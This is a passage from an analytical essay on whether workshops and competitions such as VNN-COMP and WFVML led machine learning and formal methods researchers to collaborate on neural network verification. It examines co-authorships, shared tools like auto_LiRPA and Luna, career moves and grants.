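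Competition reports are also weaker evidence than research papers, since each team may write only about its own tool. EasyChair's *Author:Matthias Althoff* lists a report by 15 people, including Zhang and the formal methods researcher Christian Schilling. It is probably from the hybrid systems competition ARCH-COMP. The report technically meets the definition, but Zhang and Schilling may hardly have discussed it with each other.

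At RWTH Aachen University, Brix published on machine translation with Hermann Ney at conferences in 2020 and 2021. dblp also lists a paper on verifying neural networks that he and Thomas Noll posted in June 2020. According to RWTH Aachen's *Christopher Brix*, his post is at the university's chair for software modelling and verification. That post places him in formal methods, but his publications before 2023 include at least two on translation and at least two on verification, counting a VNN-COMP report.

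He then wrote three papers with Zhang. ML Anthology's *Brix, Christopher* lists two of them, at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024. The first, with Kolter and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham among the co-authors, estimates which inputs can lead to a given set of outputs. The second is about cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out false solutions. Suppose the search has proved that no counterexample makes two particular ReLUs active at once. If s₁ and s₂ are 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, the verifier can add s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1 and use it in every other branch. SAT solvers similarly learn new clauses from failed branches, so the topic suits a collaboration between the two fields. The third paper, on certified training for image fingerprints, appeared at a security conference in 2025.

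Brix also took work from his own group to a machine learning venue. At an ICLR workshop in 2025, he, Noll and two others presented a paper on using graphics processors and language models to solve problems in nonlinear arithmetic.

### Sharing code without sharing authors

Joint papers don't show some of the contact between the two fields, because researchers can use each other's software without writing together. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, note that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA, a Python library from Zhang's team. NeuralSAT has the architecture of an SMT solver, which comes from formal methods, but it depends on machine learning code for the step that takes the most computation.

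In Luna, LeCates and Wu rebuilt α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that tunes its slopes, in C++. They did this because calling a Python library from a verifier written in another language adds delay and makes the two harder to combine. On the VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks that Luna supports, its bounds were at least as tight as auto_LiRPA's, and it took less time overall.

Rebuilding it required decisions that the α-CROWN algorithm does not specify, such as when to process a value that feeds several parts of a network. In the small network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two paths lead back to x, one through each ReLU. Their upper lines contribute x/2 and −x/2. Luna waits for both contributions before continuing, so they cancel and the bound is 1. LeCates and Wu write that such choices affect both speed and accuracy, but researchers seldom discuss them in print.

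Both authors are at Amherst College and neither is on the α,β-CROWN team, so a count of joint papers would show no contact between the two groups.

### Timing and rival explanations

The table shows which collaborations could have resulted from a workshop by comparing the date of the first meeting in which both sides are known to have taken part with the date of their first joint paper or preprint. It includes Zhang and Jana's collaboration, although security is a third field, because their work produced α,β-CROWN.

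| Collaboration | First known shared meeting | First joint paper | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and Barrett with Mykel Kochenderfer | none before the paper | 2017 | all at Stanford |
| Zhang and Hsieh with Jana | VNN, March 2019 | November 2020 | a mutual co-author |
| Zhang with Kolter | none before the paper | March 2021 | Zhang had joined Kolter's group |
| Wu and Barrett with Robey and Hassani | WFVML, July 2022 | June 2022 | unknown |
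| Brix with Zhang | VNN-COMP 2022 | February 2023 | unknown |
| Wu and Barrett with Wei and Chen | none known | 2023 | Wei and Chen both worked at IBM |

Reluplex, in the first row, started much of the subject and came from people in different fields at one university, Stanford. Kochenderfer and Kyle Julian had already worked on neural networks for collision avoidance, and their Stanford colleagues proved properties of those networks. Kochenderfer published his work on such systems at an aviation conference, so he belongs more to aviation than to machine learning. Bunel and colleagues also worked mostly at one university, in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science.

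A job move explains Zhang and Kolter's collaboration. Zhang became a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon in January 2021, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Huan Zhang*, and their first joint preprint came out two months later. A common adviser explains another part of the α,β-CROWN team. In *Huan Zhang (UIUC)*, Zhang names Hsieh as his doctoral supervisor at UCLA, and Shi was also at UCLA with Hsieh.

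The evidence that VNN led to a joint paper is stronger for Jana. His talk and Zhang and Hsieh's RecurJac were both on the programme at Stanford, and the three had co-authored a paper twenty months later. They could have met at the symposium, although the programme does not show whether Zhang or Hsieh attended. But Xu, the joint paper's first author, had already published with Zhang by 2019, so he could have introduced them.

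Brix and Zhang were also both involved in VNN-COMP before they wrote together, as expected. Zhang's team entered the competition in 2022, Brix co-wrote that year's report, and their first joint preprint followed in February 2023. They have no apparent common adviser or employer, so their collaboration could plausibly have started through the competition. They could also have met through Kolter or Dvijotham, who co-wrote the preprint.

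This evidence doesn't show that a meeting led to either of the two papers that clearly meet the definition. Wu and Barrett's paper with Robey and Hassani was online a month before WFVML, so the workshop gave an existing collaboration an audience. No shared workshop is known for their paper with Wei and Chen. Wei and Chen's shared employer explains why they worked together, but not how they came to work with Barrett's group.

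Grants are another possible cause. Shi and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research for supporting GenBaB, and the AI2050 programme of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, for supporting Zhang. Zhang's homepage lists his AI2050 fellowship at $300,000, and Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* includes the paper among his project's results. The money may have made the work possible, but it doesn't explain how the team members met, since four of the six had already written together in 2021.

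### Who changed fields

A job move counts here if someone who trained mainly in one field joined a group or employer that works mainly in the other. Only one of the five candidates, Brix, might meet this definition.

| Person | Earlier field | Later post | Does the move count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan Zhang | machine learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2021; Illinois, 2023 | no |
| Christopher Brix | machine translation | software verification chair, RWTH Aachen | probably |
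| Haoze Wu | formal methods | Amherst College | no |
| Krishnamurthy Dvijotham | not formal methods | Google DeepMind | no |
| Gagandeep Singh | programming languages | not needed for the test | no |

Zhang changed what machine learning researchers work on without leaving the field, although he looks like the obvious success because he now leads a group that builds formal verification tools. His doctoral thesis was called *Machine Learning with Provable Robustness Guarantees*, his supervisor and his postdoctoral host both worked in machine learning, and he has published at nearly every large machine learning conference. On his homepage, he asks for students with strong backgrounds in machine learning and artificial intelligence.

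Brix moved the other way, from machine learning into a formal methods group. By summer 2021 he was teaching a seminar there on trends in computer-aided verification, according to RWTH Aachen's *Christopher Brix*. Still, he is not a clear example of a researcher changing fields, because he had published only a few papers before the move and his work on translation overlapped with his first work on verification. The workshops probably didn't cause the move, since both groups were at the same university. His first paper with Noll came out after the Stanford symposium but a month before VNN-COMP announced its first results.

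Wu worked on Marabou with Barrett before he moved to Amherst, a liberal arts college. Luna shows that he still works on verification there. His move is weaker evidence of a link between formal methods and machine learning than a move to a machine learning group would have been.

Dvijotham was already at DeepMind when he spoke at LiVe in 2018, but he had not come from formal methods. Singh trained in programming languages, so he started in neither formal methods nor machine learning. If programming languages were counted as formal methods, he would be an example of a move between the two fields only if he had then joined a group rooted in machine learning.

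These five are well known because they stayed in research and kept publishing on verification, so they are not a representative sample of the field. Someone who left a verification group to train language models at a company might never publish on the subject again, and would be easy to miss.

### Credit from the people involved

Dates alone cannot show whether a workshop led to a collaboration or change of field, but an acknowledgement or interview could. Shi and colleagues presented their work at WFVML, but they thank only their funders. There is no known statement that any of the collaborators in the timing table met at a workshop, or that a workshop prompted Brix's change of field. The closest to direct credit comes from an unnamed participant who told the Dagstuhl organisers in 2017 that he had started a project because of their seminar.

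Even a few confirmed collaborations would not show how often workshops lead to joint work. The 88 authors at WFVML 2022 form 3,828 possible pairs. Some had already written together, and many others worked on problems too different to combine. Estimating the rate would require excluding existing collaborators, following the remaining pairs for several years, and comparing them with similar pairs who did not attend. Authors whose papers the workshop rejected would make a good comparison group, but ICML's programme lists only accepted papers.
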